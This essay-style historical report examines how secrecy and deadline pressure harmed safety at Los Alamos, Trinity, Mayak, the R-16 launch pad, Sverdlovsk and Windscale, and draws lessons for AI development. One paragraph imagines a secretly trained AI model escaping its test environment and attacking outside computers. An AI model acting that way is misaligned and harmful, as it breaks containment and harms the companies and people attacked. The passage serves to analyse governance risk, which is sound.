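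Secrecy could also slow the work. Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in three months, helped by a scheme for running several problems at once. Shortly before Trinity, they had about a month for a calculation that normally took longer. When they found an error, they kept the main deck of about 50 cards running while they reran a small deck of about ten around the mistake, then merged the correction when the small deck caught up. They met the deadline without skipping the check for errors.

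### The spies who already had clearance

This secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, who joined the laboratory at 18, approached Soviet contacts in New York in October 1944 and passed on information about the same design. He later said that he had feared an American monopoly. Neither man knew that the other was spying. Fuchs confessed in 1950. The American authorities never charged Hall, and the public learned of his role only in the 1990s. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied the design they had described.

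Richard Feynman spent much of his time at Los Alamos testing the locks. The early filing cabinets had ordinary padlocks, and he could pull papers out through a gap at the bottom without opening the padlocks. Workmen had cut a hole in the fence to avoid walking to the gate. Feynman complained about all of these lapses. When his wife died, he went to Albuquerque in a car borrowed from his friend Klaus Fuchs, who also used it to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

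Fuchs and Hall had legitimate access, so better locks would not have stopped them, though tighter compartments might have limited what they learned. Los Alamos let its scientists talk to one another far more freely than Oak Ridge did, which helped them solve problems and probably helped the spies too. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge as a health physics officer, a job that took him around the plant measuring radiation. Letting safety staff see everything therefore conflicts with security. But at Oak Ridge the Army hid the danger of uranium solutions from the people who handled them, and it is hard to see how that improved security.

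### Trinity's fallout

The project tested its plutonium bomb at Trinity on July 16, 1945. The forecasters expected the best weather between July 18 and 21. But President Truman was about to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam and wanted the result beforehand, so Groves kept to the earlier date. There were thunderstorms that morning, and rain could have washed radioactive dust onto nearby communities. Groves and Oppenheimer waited an hour and a half and then went ahead.

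The project had prepared for fallout. Its doctors sent out monitors with radiation meters, and soldiers stood by with trucks in case they had to evacuate ranches and small towns. But nobody warned the residents, either before the test or after it. The Army announced that an ammunition dump had blown up. Its statement added that gas shells might make it necessary to move a few civilians, which would have explained an evacuation without mentioning radiation.

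The Army evacuated no one. The day after the test, monitors near a canyon with some of the highest readings found a house that the Army's survey had missed, where a couple lived with their grandson. On July 21 Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a strip about 90 miles long and 30 wide. He wanted any later test held at least 150 miles from where people lived. Many families drank rainwater from their roofs. Nobody measured how much radioactive material they swallowed, so later estimates of the harm are very uncertain.

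The deadline explains why the project accepted unfavorable weather, but not why it failed to warn ranchers to stay indoors and cover their cisterns. A warning would not have caused any delay, but it would have revealed that something unusual had happened, and Groves put secrecy ahead of warning them.

### Two deaths after the surrender

Nuclear material is critical when each split atom leads, on average, to one more, which keeps a chain reaction going. A lump of plutonium that is safe by itself can become critical if a surrounding material reflects escaping neutrons back into it. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, emerge at once, but a small fraction emerge seconds later, and near the threshold these give a person time to react. If the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, the power multiplies in a tiny fraction of a second.

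The physicists at Los Alamos needed to know the exact critical threshold to design bombs. They found it by bringing pieces together by hand while listening to neutron counters. On the night of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone to finish an experiment he had begun that day. He was stacking tungsten carbide bricks, 4.4 kilograms each, around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. As he moved the last brick over the stack, the counters showed that it would take the assembly past critical. He pulled his hand back, and the brick slipped and fell onto the middle. He pushed it off at once and took the stack apart. The burst released only about as much energy as it takes to boil a liter of water, but he received around 510 rem of radiation and died within a month. An Army guard who was present but not helping received about 50 rem.

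On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin showed several colleagues a similar experiment with the same sphere. This time the reflector was two beryllium half-shells. Slotin held the upper one with his thumb through a hole in the top and slowly lowered it. One edge rested on the lower shell and the other on the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and the shells closed. Cleary, who was present, later said he saw a blue light and felt intense heat, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Slotin knocked the shells apart with his hands. He had received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The other seven people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

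Both men had working instruments and understood the physics. What they lacked was an arrangement in which a slip would separate the pieces. With a reflector held above the plutonium, gravity closes the assembly. If a machine raises the last piece from below, it can let go when an alarm sounds, and gravity pulls the pieces apart. The operator can also stand somewhere else. After Slotin's death Los Alamos ran these experiments by remote control, and accidents became much less harmful:

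| Date | Experiment at Los Alamos | Atoms split | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 6, 1945 | Uranium cubes in a tank of water, people nearby | 3–4 × 10^16 | 66 rep (an older unit, roughly comparable) |
| August 21, 1945 | Bricks stacked by hand around plutonium | 10^16 | 510 rem, fatal |
| May 21, 1946 | Beryllium shell lowered by hand over plutonium | 3 × 10^15 | 2,100 rem, fatal |
| February 1, 1951 | Two pieces of uranium in water, remote control | 10^17 | none |

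The 1951 accident split about ten times as many atoms as Daghlian's, and the laboratory was using the room again two days later.

### How much the deadline explains

Japan announced its surrender on August 15, 1945, six days before Daghlian's accident and nine months before Slotin's. No wartime deadline forced either man to work as he did. Daghlian could have waited until morning, and Slotin was only giving a demonstration.

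The laboratory first worked by hand because it needed critical masses quickly during the war and had not stopped to build remote equipment. In the accident of June 1945, six weeks before Trinity, water leaked into the box of uranium sooner than expected. The tank had no emergency shutoff, and the valves for filling and draining it were 15 feet apart. Three people were exposed to radiation but survived, and the uranium was back in use within three days. The laboratory continued to work by hand even after Daghlian died, and by 1946 it did so out of habit rather than urgency.

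Slotin's temperament mattered too. *The Heart of a Nuclear Bomb and “Tickling the Dragon’s Tail”*, from the popular history site Today I Found Out, reports that before he came to Los Alamos, he crawled under a running reactor at Oak Ridge to fix an instrument because he did not want to wait a day for the reactor to shut down. It puts his dose at 87 rad. He probably acted out of both wartime haste and bravado.

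Later accidents suggest that even small, private deadlines can lead people to take safety shortcuts. Accidents with critical experiments and small reactors killed 12 people worldwide between 1945 and 1997, and ten of those deaths came after 1946. In 1968 two Soviet specialists who had theater tickets for a Friday evening stayed late that day to repeat an experiment with one change. They left a reflector in the wrong position and a warning instrument switched off, and both died. Investigators blamed overconfidence and haste.

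At Hanford, DuPont worked to the same wartime schedule as Los Alamos but still tested every slug and tripled the control rods. DuPont was an industrial company with established procedures, while the critical experiments at Los Alamos depended on the manual skill of a few gifted people. The contrast suggests that pressure alone did not determine how careful people were.

Germany, the rival that had justified the pressure, had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, though Washington did not know it. In late 1944 American investigators in captured Strasbourg found papers showing that the German work was far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around the end of that year because the German threat had been his reason to build the bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and over the next seven months the work went faster than ever.

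## Soviet plutonium, missile and anthrax programs, 1948–1979

Unlike the Manhattan Project, whose rival had mostly given up, the Soviet Union was racing a country that already had the bomb. To catch up, Stalin's government built a nuclear industry in about four years, in secret, with help from spies at Los Alamos and the labor of tens of thousands of prisoners. The Soviet Union later ran its missile and germ-weapon programs with much the same secrecy. Accidents in these programs hurt far more people than those at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, but they are only partial evidence of what racing does to safety. Deadline pressure explains the missile explosion of 1960 fairly well, but only part of the harm at the plutonium works and very little of the anthrax leak of 1979.

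### The reactor fuel of 1949

The first reactor at the Mayak plutonium works, near Kyshtym in the southern Urals, reached its design power of 100 megawatts in June 1948 and soon began to leak. The uranium sat in aluminum-lined channels through a stack of graphite, and cooling water flowed around it. The linings corroded and let water into the graphite, and after each leak the operators stopped the reactor for up to ten hours to dry it out. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) recounts that by January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the project's leaders shut the reactor down to replace every lining.

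The workers first had to remove the fuel. Normally, used uranium slugs fell from the bottom of the reactor into water, which shielded the staff. But the fall could damage the slugs, and the project had to reuse them because it had no second load. The reactor held 120 to 130 tons of uranium. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* reports that Soviet mines in Central Asia yielded enough ore for about 25 tons of metal in 1947 and roughly twice that in 1948. Most of the first load had come from captured German stocks and from mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia. At the 1948 rate, the Central Asian mines would have needed more than two years to replace that load.

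Workers used hand tools to pull close to 80,000 intensely radioactive slugs up through the top of the reactor and into the hall where the workers stood. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb program, joined in and took a large dose himself. The reactor restarted on March 26, the plant produced its first plutonium metal on April 16, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August. This is among the clearest cases in any weapons program of sacrificing health to save time.

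Routine work at Mayak was also dangerous. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, a study of the closed city where Mayak's workers lived, gives average external doses of around 200 milligrays (20 rem) a year or more until 1953, roughly ten times today's usual limit for radiation workers. Some people accumulated up to 10 grays (1,000 rem). That is about twice the dose that killed Harry Daghlian at Los Alamos, but they received it over a long period, which gives the body some chance to repair itself. Doctors diagnosed some workers with chronic radiation syndrome, an illness caused by repeated exposure.

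Many workers also breathed in plutonium dust. They took in the most between 1949 and 1958, when the plant had no personal respirators. Later studies of more than 25,000 workers found that cancers of the lung, liver and bone, where plutonium collects, became more common as the dose rose.

Mayak's managers had written records of their workers' gamma doses, though they may not have understood what plutonium dust would do. Staff wore film badges for gamma rays almost from the first day, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*, and the Soviet authorities had adopted radiation safety rules in 1948. Researchers who study these workers often blame ignorance, and they are partly right, since the same paper reports that Mayak began to monitor inhaled plutonium only in the 1960s.

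Average doses fell after 1953 even though output kept rising. Diakov estimates that the first reactor ran at around 180 megawatts in the early 1950s and about 600 from the middle of the decade, by which time Mayak also had several larger reactors. Some improvements helped both to lower doses and to raise output. For example, the next three reactors had a leak detector in every channel, so workers could change a faulty lining without stopping the reactor. If making plutonium had required such high doses, they would have risen with production. The plant could probably have protected its workers better from the start by spending more time and money, and its leaders probably did not think the protection was worth it.

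### The river and the waste tank

To extract plutonium, chemists dissolve the used fuel in acid, which leaves a large volume of radioactive liquid. Mayak poured much of it into the Techa, a small river that people downstream used for drinking and cooking. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, which draws on a long-running study of the riverside villages, puts the total at 76 million cubic meters of waste containing 2.75 million curies. About 95% of the radioactivity went into the river between March 1950 and November 1951.

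The dumping peaked after the first bomb test in August 1949, so the hurry to build that bomb can't explain it. The program's leaders kept demanding more plutonium, and the river was the quickest place to put the waste.

In 1950 some 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream. The authorities began to restrict use of the water in 1951, and from 1953 they moved about 7,500 people away from the upper river. Standring, Dowdall and Strand point out in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (2009) that the villagers had received most of their dose by then. Average doses in the evacuated settlements ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts (3.5 to 170 rem). The plant was a state secret, so officials could hardly tell people why they should stop drinking from the river.

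Mayak kept its most radioactive waste in cooled steel tanks, which needed constant attention because radioactive decay heats the liquid. A Medley of Potpourri's *Kyshtym disaster* (2020), a blog post, describes poor monitoring of the coolers and the tanks' contents. In 1957 one tank's cooling failed and nobody repaired it. The water boiled away, leaving a crust of nitrate and acetate salts from the plant's extraction process. The dry mixture was explosive, because nitrate supplies oxygen that lets acetate burn, and it blew up that September.

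The explosion released about 20 million curies, seven times as much as the plant had put into the Techa. Around 90% of it fell close to the tank. The wind carried the rest northeast in a strip some 300 kilometers long, across land where 270,000 people lived. The authorities eventually moved about 10,200 of them. Standring and colleagues give an average bone-marrow dose of 570 millisieverts for the 1,054 residents of the three nearest villages.

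By 1957 the Soviet Union had had the bomb for eight years, and no particular deadline caused the neglect of the cooler. But the early rush may have left Mayak with equipment that was hard to monitor and repair, which the plant then kept using. Mayak's earlier waste also caused trouble years later. Lake Karachay, which the plant used as a waste pond, partly dried out in the spring of 1967, and the wind spread radioactive sediment over 1,800 square kilometers.

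### The missile on the pad

The Soviet Union was not mass-producing intercontinental missiles in the autumn of 1960, although its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted at the United Nations that it was turning out strategic rockets like sausages. Its only type of intercontinental missile, the R-7, took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch. Mikhail Yangel's new R-16 would be ready much faster because its liquid propellants could stay in the tanks for a while, but they were poisonous and corrosive and ignited on contact with each other.

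Yangel and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted a successful launch before November 7, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The date had no military significance. Work on the missile was ahead of schedule, according to the rocket designer Boris Chertok, whose history is a source for Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*.

The crew fueled the first R-16 at Baikonur on October 23. Everyone without a task should then have left the pad, but about 150 people remained, including Yangel and Nedelin. Nedelin chaired the commission overseeing the launch and outranked both the range commander and the officer in charge of testing. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, neither man felt able to enforce the rules in front of Nedelin.

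Thin membranes kept the liquids out of the engines until shortly before launch. That evening, the crew sent a command to burst a membrane in the second stage, but a faulty control panel burst one in the first stage instead. The crew had no instrument to show which membrane had burst, so specialists stood inside the tail of the rocket and listened. A short circuit then fired some of the engine valves and disabled a power distributor.

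With fuel in the missile's pipes, its seals would begin to fail in a day or two. The range had no procedure for draining it, and a drained missile would have to go back to the factory. Preparing a second missile would take at least a month, according to a Baikonur veteran's account published by the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, and the launch would then miss November 7. When some staff suggested draining the missile anyway, Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no chance to do that in a nuclear war. The commission decided to repair the missile on the pad with its tanks full.

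The fatal mistake involved a rotating switch that gave the missile its commands in flight order. Tests on October 24 had left the switch in its last position, and turning it back to zero meant passing the position that started the second-stage engine. This would have been harmless with the missile's power off, but the crew was doing several jobs at once to make up time and had already connected the batteries and burst the second stage's membranes. At 6:45 p.m. an operator reset the switch, and the second-stage engine fired straight down into the full tanks of the first stage.

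The official investigation found that the fire would not have happened if the crew had reset the switch before turning on the power, rather than after. *Challenge to Apollo*, a NASA history of the Soviet space program, adds that the control system had no circuit to block a stray command. On a relaxed schedule, the same flaw might still have destroyed the missile, but with the pad empty, few people, if any, would have died. Instead, 200 to 250 people were close by. Nedelin was sitting 15 to 20 meters from the rocket. Yangel survived because he had gone off to smoke with colleagues, two of whom hoped to persuade him to postpone the launch.

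Estimates of the death toll range from fewer than 80 to 165. An official list from late October 1960 had 74 dead at the pad and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 people who later died in hospital and two soldiers found dead outside the site, for a total of 92. A state commission in 1994 counted only four later deaths, for a total of 78. *Challenge to Apollo* uses Chertok's figure of 126. The fire burned many bodies beyond recognition, and the victims belonged to several military units and design bureaus. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and told other victims' families to give the same explanation. The secrecy lasted almost 30 years, so nobody could check the list while memories were fresh.

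Secrecy also did harm on the day of the accident. By one account, the launch team lacked a diagram of the missile's wiring because guards had turned away the engineer who was bringing it to the pad. When the first survivors reached the hospital, officials would not say which chemical had poisoned them, and the doctors had to ask several times.

The shortcut didn't save any time either. Draining the first R-16 would have taken perhaps a month, but the next one didn't fly until February 2, 1961, more than three months later. *The Nedelin Disaster* attributes the accident to Nedelin. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) blames a systemic failure of safety management that grew out of Soviet political and cultural values. These explanations are broadly compatible. Nedelin was reckless, and this was so deadly because the only officers who could have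 cleared the pad were his subordinates.

### Anthrax from a program that officially did not exist

The United States ended its germ weapons program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its program, according to Infection Control Today. Of these cases, this one most resembles a government secretly rebuilding AI under a restraint agreement, although the Soviet program never stopped.

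One of its sites, Compound 19, was in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. In April 1979, people south of the site began to die of anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats the usual explanation that someone at the plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it, so the machines blew spores into the open air for several hours. This account is plausible, but it rests on insiders' recollections, and no published Soviet investigation confirms it. If it is right, a note at the shift change or a switch that stopped the machines when a filter was missing could have prevented the leak. There is no sign that anyone was working to a deadline.

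Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented this story in the United States, and several American scientists who heard them found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. Some of those scientists got into Sverdlovsk only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied on gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a government list of 68 dead whose relatives qualified for compensation. It identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

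They then worked out where and when the spores had escaped:

1. They mapped the probable daytime whereabouts of 66 patients in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip that began at Compound 19 and ran about 4 kilometers south to the edge of the city.
2. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.
3. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, April 2, so these men could not have breathed in the spores there any earlier.
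4. The first patient fell ill on April 4. Between the start of the classes and that first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2.

The investigators also estimated the size of the leak from cases at a ceramics factory 2.8 kilometers downwind, where about 2% of the 450 workers in one workshop fell ill. They used this rate and a standard model of how a plume spreads to calculate that between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores had escaped. At the low end, a worker there would have inhaled about nine spores. A plant that handled anthrax in bulk upwind of thousands of people therefore had practically no room for error.

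Doctors could have saved many of the victims with antibiotics, which can prevent anthrax if people take them before they fall ill. Most patients had some time, since illness most often began nine or ten days after exposure. But the city's doctors did not know what had happened. A laboratory confirmed anthrax on April 11, and the case list shows that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. Medical teams then gave preventive antibiotics to the patients' households, and posters warned about meat, although anthrax hardly ever passes between people and many of the patients had inhaled it at work. Vaccination in the affected district, which started in mid-April, was better targeted.

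If the staff of Compound 19 learned of the missing filter within hours, a phone call that day would have directed doctors to the people who had been exposed, but it would also have revealed that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. Secrecy did not protect even the program's own people, since five residents of Compound 19 were among the dead.

### How much of this a democracy or a company would share

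Some Soviet engineers took care even when rushed. In the same autumn as the R-16 explosion, another team at the same launch site was hurrying to put the first human in orbit before the Americans. Its leaders aimed for December 1960 but insisted on more uncrewed flights first. A test capsule carrying two dogs went up on December 1. Its braking engine misfired about a day later, and the capsule self-destructed to keep it out of foreign hands. On December 22, an upper-stage engine cut out early on another test flight. The team gave up the December date, fixed the faults, and launched Yuri Gagarin in April 1961. The mission included bringing the cosmonaut back alive, whereas the R-16 could have succeeded without any attention to the safety of the people on the pad. Similarly, DuPont kept its extra fuel tubes at Hanford despite the wartime rush because plutonium production depended on them.

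The two countries differed most in their indifference to workers. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* notes that Mayak's workers received substantially larger external doses than Hanford's, and on average inhaled far more plutonium than Americans or Britons in similar jobs. Hanford was also making plutonium in a hurry, so the race can't explain the gap. Medvedev describes a camp of more than 20,000 prisoners who helped build Mayak. Prisoners also built the secret city where the bombs were designed. A December 1948 order sent 2,000 people from there who had served their sentences to a labor camp in the Far East, apparently because they knew where the city was. A democracy would find it hard to treat workers like this, and a company's engineers can resign or sue.

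People living near the sites had much less protection, even in the United States. Hanford released radioactive iodine over farms in 1945 without telling the farmers, and the Army did not warn the ranchers around Trinity. In both countries, people could not object to risks they did not know they were bearing. American secrecy ended sooner and usually covered less of public life, but it was similar while it lasted.

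Democracies and companies also make ordinary engineering mistakes. NASA's *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* examines eight accidents and close calls in American, Soviet and commercial programs. Weak control of risks, incomplete procedures and inadequate inspection are among the most frequent causes, and all three contributed to the R-16 explosion. The official inquiry into the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger cited schedule pressure and a weak safety system as well as the faulty seal. But that inquiry published its findings, and NASA did not fly another shuttle for more than two and a half years. The Soviet commission of 1960 wanted a new R-16 test within weeks, and its report stayed in a closed archive for decades.

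A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI model would face the same choice as the officials at Compound 19. If the model escaped its test environment and began breaking into outside computers, the companies under attack would need to know quickly what they were dealing with, but an honest warning would reveal that the government had broken the agreement. For the same reason, the government could not invite outside evaluators in beforehand. A democracy would have the same motive to keep quiet, and a company working under government secrecy might break the law by speaking up. Once an agreement has openly collapsed, this particular motive mostly disappears because there is no longer a violation to hide. In this respect, the months of cheating before a collapse could be more dangerous than the open race that follows.

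## The Windscale fire and the hurry to beat a test ban, 1957

On October 10, 1957, workers at Windscale, a plutonium works on the northwest coast of England, looked into one of its two reactors and saw red-hot fuel. It had probably been burning for about two days. The fire was the worst nuclear accident in British history. At the time, Britain was hurrying to finish a hydrogen bomb before an expected international halt to nuclear testing.

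### Why Britain was in a hurry

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but Congress ended nearly all nuclear cooperation in 1946. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, but fell behind again four weeks later when the United States exploded the first hydrogen device. In July 1954 the cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb too. By then the Labour Party and the trade unions were calling for a halt to testing, and the Eisenhower administration liked the idea, having just finished a series of tests. A halt before Britain could test a hydrogen bomb would have left it permanently without one.

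*A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, from the London defense institute RUSI, explains that a moratorium between Washington and Moscow would have made further British tests politically untenable. The British government also hoped that a successful bomb would persuade the Americans to share their designs again, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan called "the great prize." The first test, on May 15, 1957, yielded about 0.3 megatons. Ministers had already told the press that it was in the megaton range, and they decided not to correct this. Another test in June yielded even less, so the designers had to try again with less time left.

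A government can sincerely want a test ban and still rush to finish its own weapon first, as Macmillan's may have done. *'So sophisticated and so barbarous'*, a paper on British testing in 1961–62, uses archival records to argue that Britain was always reluctant to test and that even its weapons laboratory worked to support a ban.

### Air cooling and Cockcroft's follies

Each Windscale reactor, or pile, was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium fuel in finned aluminum cans. Workers pushed fresh cans in at the front, and used ones fell out at the back into water. Hanford had cooled its reactors with water, but the only suitable British site would have needed a large purification plant, which might have delayed the project by two years. Engineers also feared that a water-cooled pile that lost its coolant could run out of control within seconds. They chose to blow air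 through the channels and up a 400-foot chimney. This saved time and removed that danger, but smoke from any fire in the pile would also go up the chimney.

Terence Price, who joined the Harwell research laboratory in 1947, calculated what a fire in the piles would release. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, saying that nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Price took his worry to his superiors. Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, came back from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. By then construction of the chimneys was well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top instead of the base. The production engineers' office called them Cockcroft's follies, and many people resented the expense and the delay.

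The schedule was tight even then. According to the official historian Lorna Arnold, quoted in Lowry (2017), staff spent three weeks in August and September 1950 trimming a strip a sixteenth of an inch wide from each of a million cooling fins by hand. Aluminum absorbs some neutrons, so trimming the fins left more neutrons for the chain reaction. The first pile started in October 1950 with its filters in place, and its plutonium was still ready in time for Britain's first bomb test in 1952.

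### Energy in the graphite, and new cartridges

Neutrons from the fuel knock carbon atoms in graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy. If the graphite gets hot enough, the atoms slip back and release that energy as heat, which can trigger further releases. American scientists had warned the British that a sudden release could start a fire. After the piles began running, the graphite sometimes heated up unexpectedly.

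The operators dealt with this by annealing, a controlled release of the stored energy. They reduced the cooling air and used the nuclear reaction to heat the graphite above about 250°C. Once the energy began to come out, the heat was supposed to spread through the rest of the block by itself. Over the years, it became harder to get all the energy out. The operators also left longer intervals between anneals, which meant fewer interruptions to production but let more energy build up. The anneal in October 1957 came after some 40,000 megawatt-days of operation.

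Meanwhile, the hydrogen bomb program needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Windscale had no time to build a new reactor for it, so engineers loaded the first pile with cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy, in which neutrons turn lithium into tritium. The alloy burns readily. When the designers asked for much more tritium, the engineers made more room inside the cartridges by thinning the aluminum cladding that separated the alloy from a stream of hot air. Technical staff warned about the fire risk, but their superiors overrode them.

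The changes also made the pile run hotter and moved its hottest spots, but the thermocouples that measured temperatures in the core stayed where the original designers had placed them. There were too few of them for annealing anyway, because the designers had not known it would be necessary.

### The second heating

The anneal began on October 7. Temperatures soon started to fall across most of the pile, as if the release had stalled, and on the morning of October 8 the operators used the nuclear reaction to heat it a second time. The official inquiry later concluded that parts of the graphite had still been getting hotter, and that the second heating was too soon and too rapid. David Mosey, who spent 30 years in the Canadian nuclear industry, points out in a book discussed in Nuclear Engineering International that the person in charge had only a memo of less than a hundred words to go by.

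Early on October 10, the temperature reading from one thermocouple was climbing when it should have been falling, and it eventually reached about 400°C. The operators turned up the fans to cool the pile, but the extra air fed a fire they didn't know about. Radiation rose in the chimney, and they took this as a sign of a burst cartridge, a fault they had dealt with before. When they finally opened an inspection plug, they saw glowing fuel, and Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, estimated that about 120 channels were burning.

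Men tried to push the cartridges out with steel rods, but many had jammed. Carbon dioxide had no effect. Water might have reacted with the hot metal to produce hydrogen and cause an explosion, but on October 11 Tuohy decided to risk it. The hoses did little at first. The flames died down after he also switched off the fans, which had kept the temperature bearable for the firefighters.

The inquiry thought it most likely that the second heating had burst one or more cans of ordinary uranium fuel, and that the exposed uranium had reacted with the air, but it could not rule out a lithium-magnesium cartridge as the source. Arnold, writing more than 30 years later with access to the government's files, also found the exact cause unclear. This makes it hard to say how much the hurry to beat a test ban contributed, because the lithium-magnesium cartridges were in the pile to meet the hydrogen bomb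 schedule, whereas uranium fuel had been there from the beginning. Whichever failed first, the burning magnesium made the fire worse.

### What escaped, and what the filters caught

Iodine-131 was the main worry, because children take it in with milk. An early estimate put the release at about 740 terabecquerels (20,000 curies). The reactor's instruments provided little data on the release, so Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, worked backward from environmental measurements and a new analysis of the weather. They found that the plume had reached further east than earlier studies had assumed, and raised the estimate to 1,800 terabecquerels (about 49,000 curies), give or take a factor of two. That is still several times less than the iodine-131 Hanford released during normal operation in 1945.

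The authorities tested local milk and banned its sale wherever it exceeded 3.7 kilobecquerels a liter, a limit meant to keep a child's thyroid dose below 200 milligrays. The ban covered about 500 square kilometers and lasted around six weeks in the worst-affected strip, and some three million liters were poured away. The ban was not fully effective. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) reports that the highest thyroid dose among 29 children monitored was 160 milligrays, and that others who drank local milk may have received up to 360. If the ban had worked perfectly, it would have roughly halved the total thyroid dose in the surrounding area. Villagers along the Techa, by contrast, drank water contaminated with Mayak's waste for more than a year before anyone restricted its use.

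The original dose estimates suggested perhaps 60 thyroid cancers across Europe, about eight of them near Windscale. The larger release figure implied several dozen more cancers of all kinds than previously estimated, according to Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007). A 1988 British government report had estimated about 100 eventual deaths and 90 nonfatal cancers.

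Researchers have not found these cancers in the population, but there are too few thyroid cancer cases to settle much. McNally and colleagues followed people born in the county between 1950 and 1958 and counted their thyroid cancers from 1981 to 2020. There were none among the 643 people born in the most contaminated area, where about one was expected based on the rate in the rest of the county. With the next most contaminated area included, there were five cases, compared with about seven expected. The confidence interval still allows for about four extra cases in the two areas together. In *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*, McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues tracked, over 50 years, 470 men who had fought the fire or cleaned up after it. They found more deaths from circulatory disease than expected, but no clear long-term harm from the accident.

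Cockcroft's filters trapped about 95% of the radioactive dust, by the usual estimate, so without them about 20 times as much dust would have blown over northern England. The filters were much less effective against iodine. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a review of the element's chemical forms, explains that this was because much of the iodine left the fire as a vapor.

Price had mainly worried that a cartridge might break open on its way out of the pile and catch fire, and had not predicted that an anneal would set fire to the core. The filters still helped because they stood between any burning fuel and the countryside, however the fire started. A check designed to catch one known fault would probably have missed this one.

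### Macmillan keeps the report secret

Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry, also ran the weapons laboratory that used Windscale's plutonium, so he was hardly independent. His team of five interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and reported on October 26, about two weeks after the fire went out. Penney praised the staff's response to the fire but strongly criticized technical and organizational failings. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, wanted the government to publish the whole report.

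Macmillan refused to publish the full report. He was close to restoring nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that its opponents there would use the accident against him. *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998) reports that a private secretary had told him the report was too technical to be worth reading, but that Arnold later found Macmillan's copy with red notes on every page. The government published a shorter white paper in November. In his introduction, Macmillan attributed the fire partly to inadequate instruments and partly to errors of judgment by the staff. He kept the full report even from Sir Christopher Hinton, who had been in charge of building the piles.

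The two governments signed their nuclear agreement in July 1958. Penney's report stayed secret until 1988, a year before the Soviet Union acknowledged the waste tank explosion at Mayak, as IOP Publishing's *journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* points out. But Britain announced the fire at once and set up a nuclear inspectorate afterward. The white paper had implicitly blamed Ronald Gausden, who managed the piles. He joined the inspectorate in 1960 and later became its chief.

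### How much haste was to blame

Arnold wrote her history, *Windscale 1957*, partly because she thought the government had treated the operators unfairly. She cited a range of deficiencies at the plant and called the fire "an accident waiting to happen." Duco (2003), in *Nuclear accidents*, also thinks an accident was bound to happen. He blames the tight schedule, shortages of staff and equipment, weak organization, and a poor understanding of what was happening in the graphite. *windscale accident*, a page on the French educational site La Radioactivité, attributes the fire to ignorance alone.

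Ignorance and haste are hard to separate as causes of the fire. The British had heard of the danger from the Americans but did not know in detail how irradiated graphite behaves. They could have learned more by experimenting on it or by stopping the pile to install more thermocouples, but both would have taken time. Haste is also the best explanation for why they ran the pile hotter than its designers had intended and filled it with flammable cartridges over the staff's objections.

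The hurry explains the organizational failings much less well. Mosey notes that nobody had clearly divided responsibility for safety among the chief safety officer, the medical officer and the radiation protection officer. Sorting that out, or writing proper instructions for an anneal, would have taken a few people a few weeks while the pile kept running. Managers under pressure may not have got round to it, but doing it would not have delayed the hydrogen bomb.

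### A ban as a deadline

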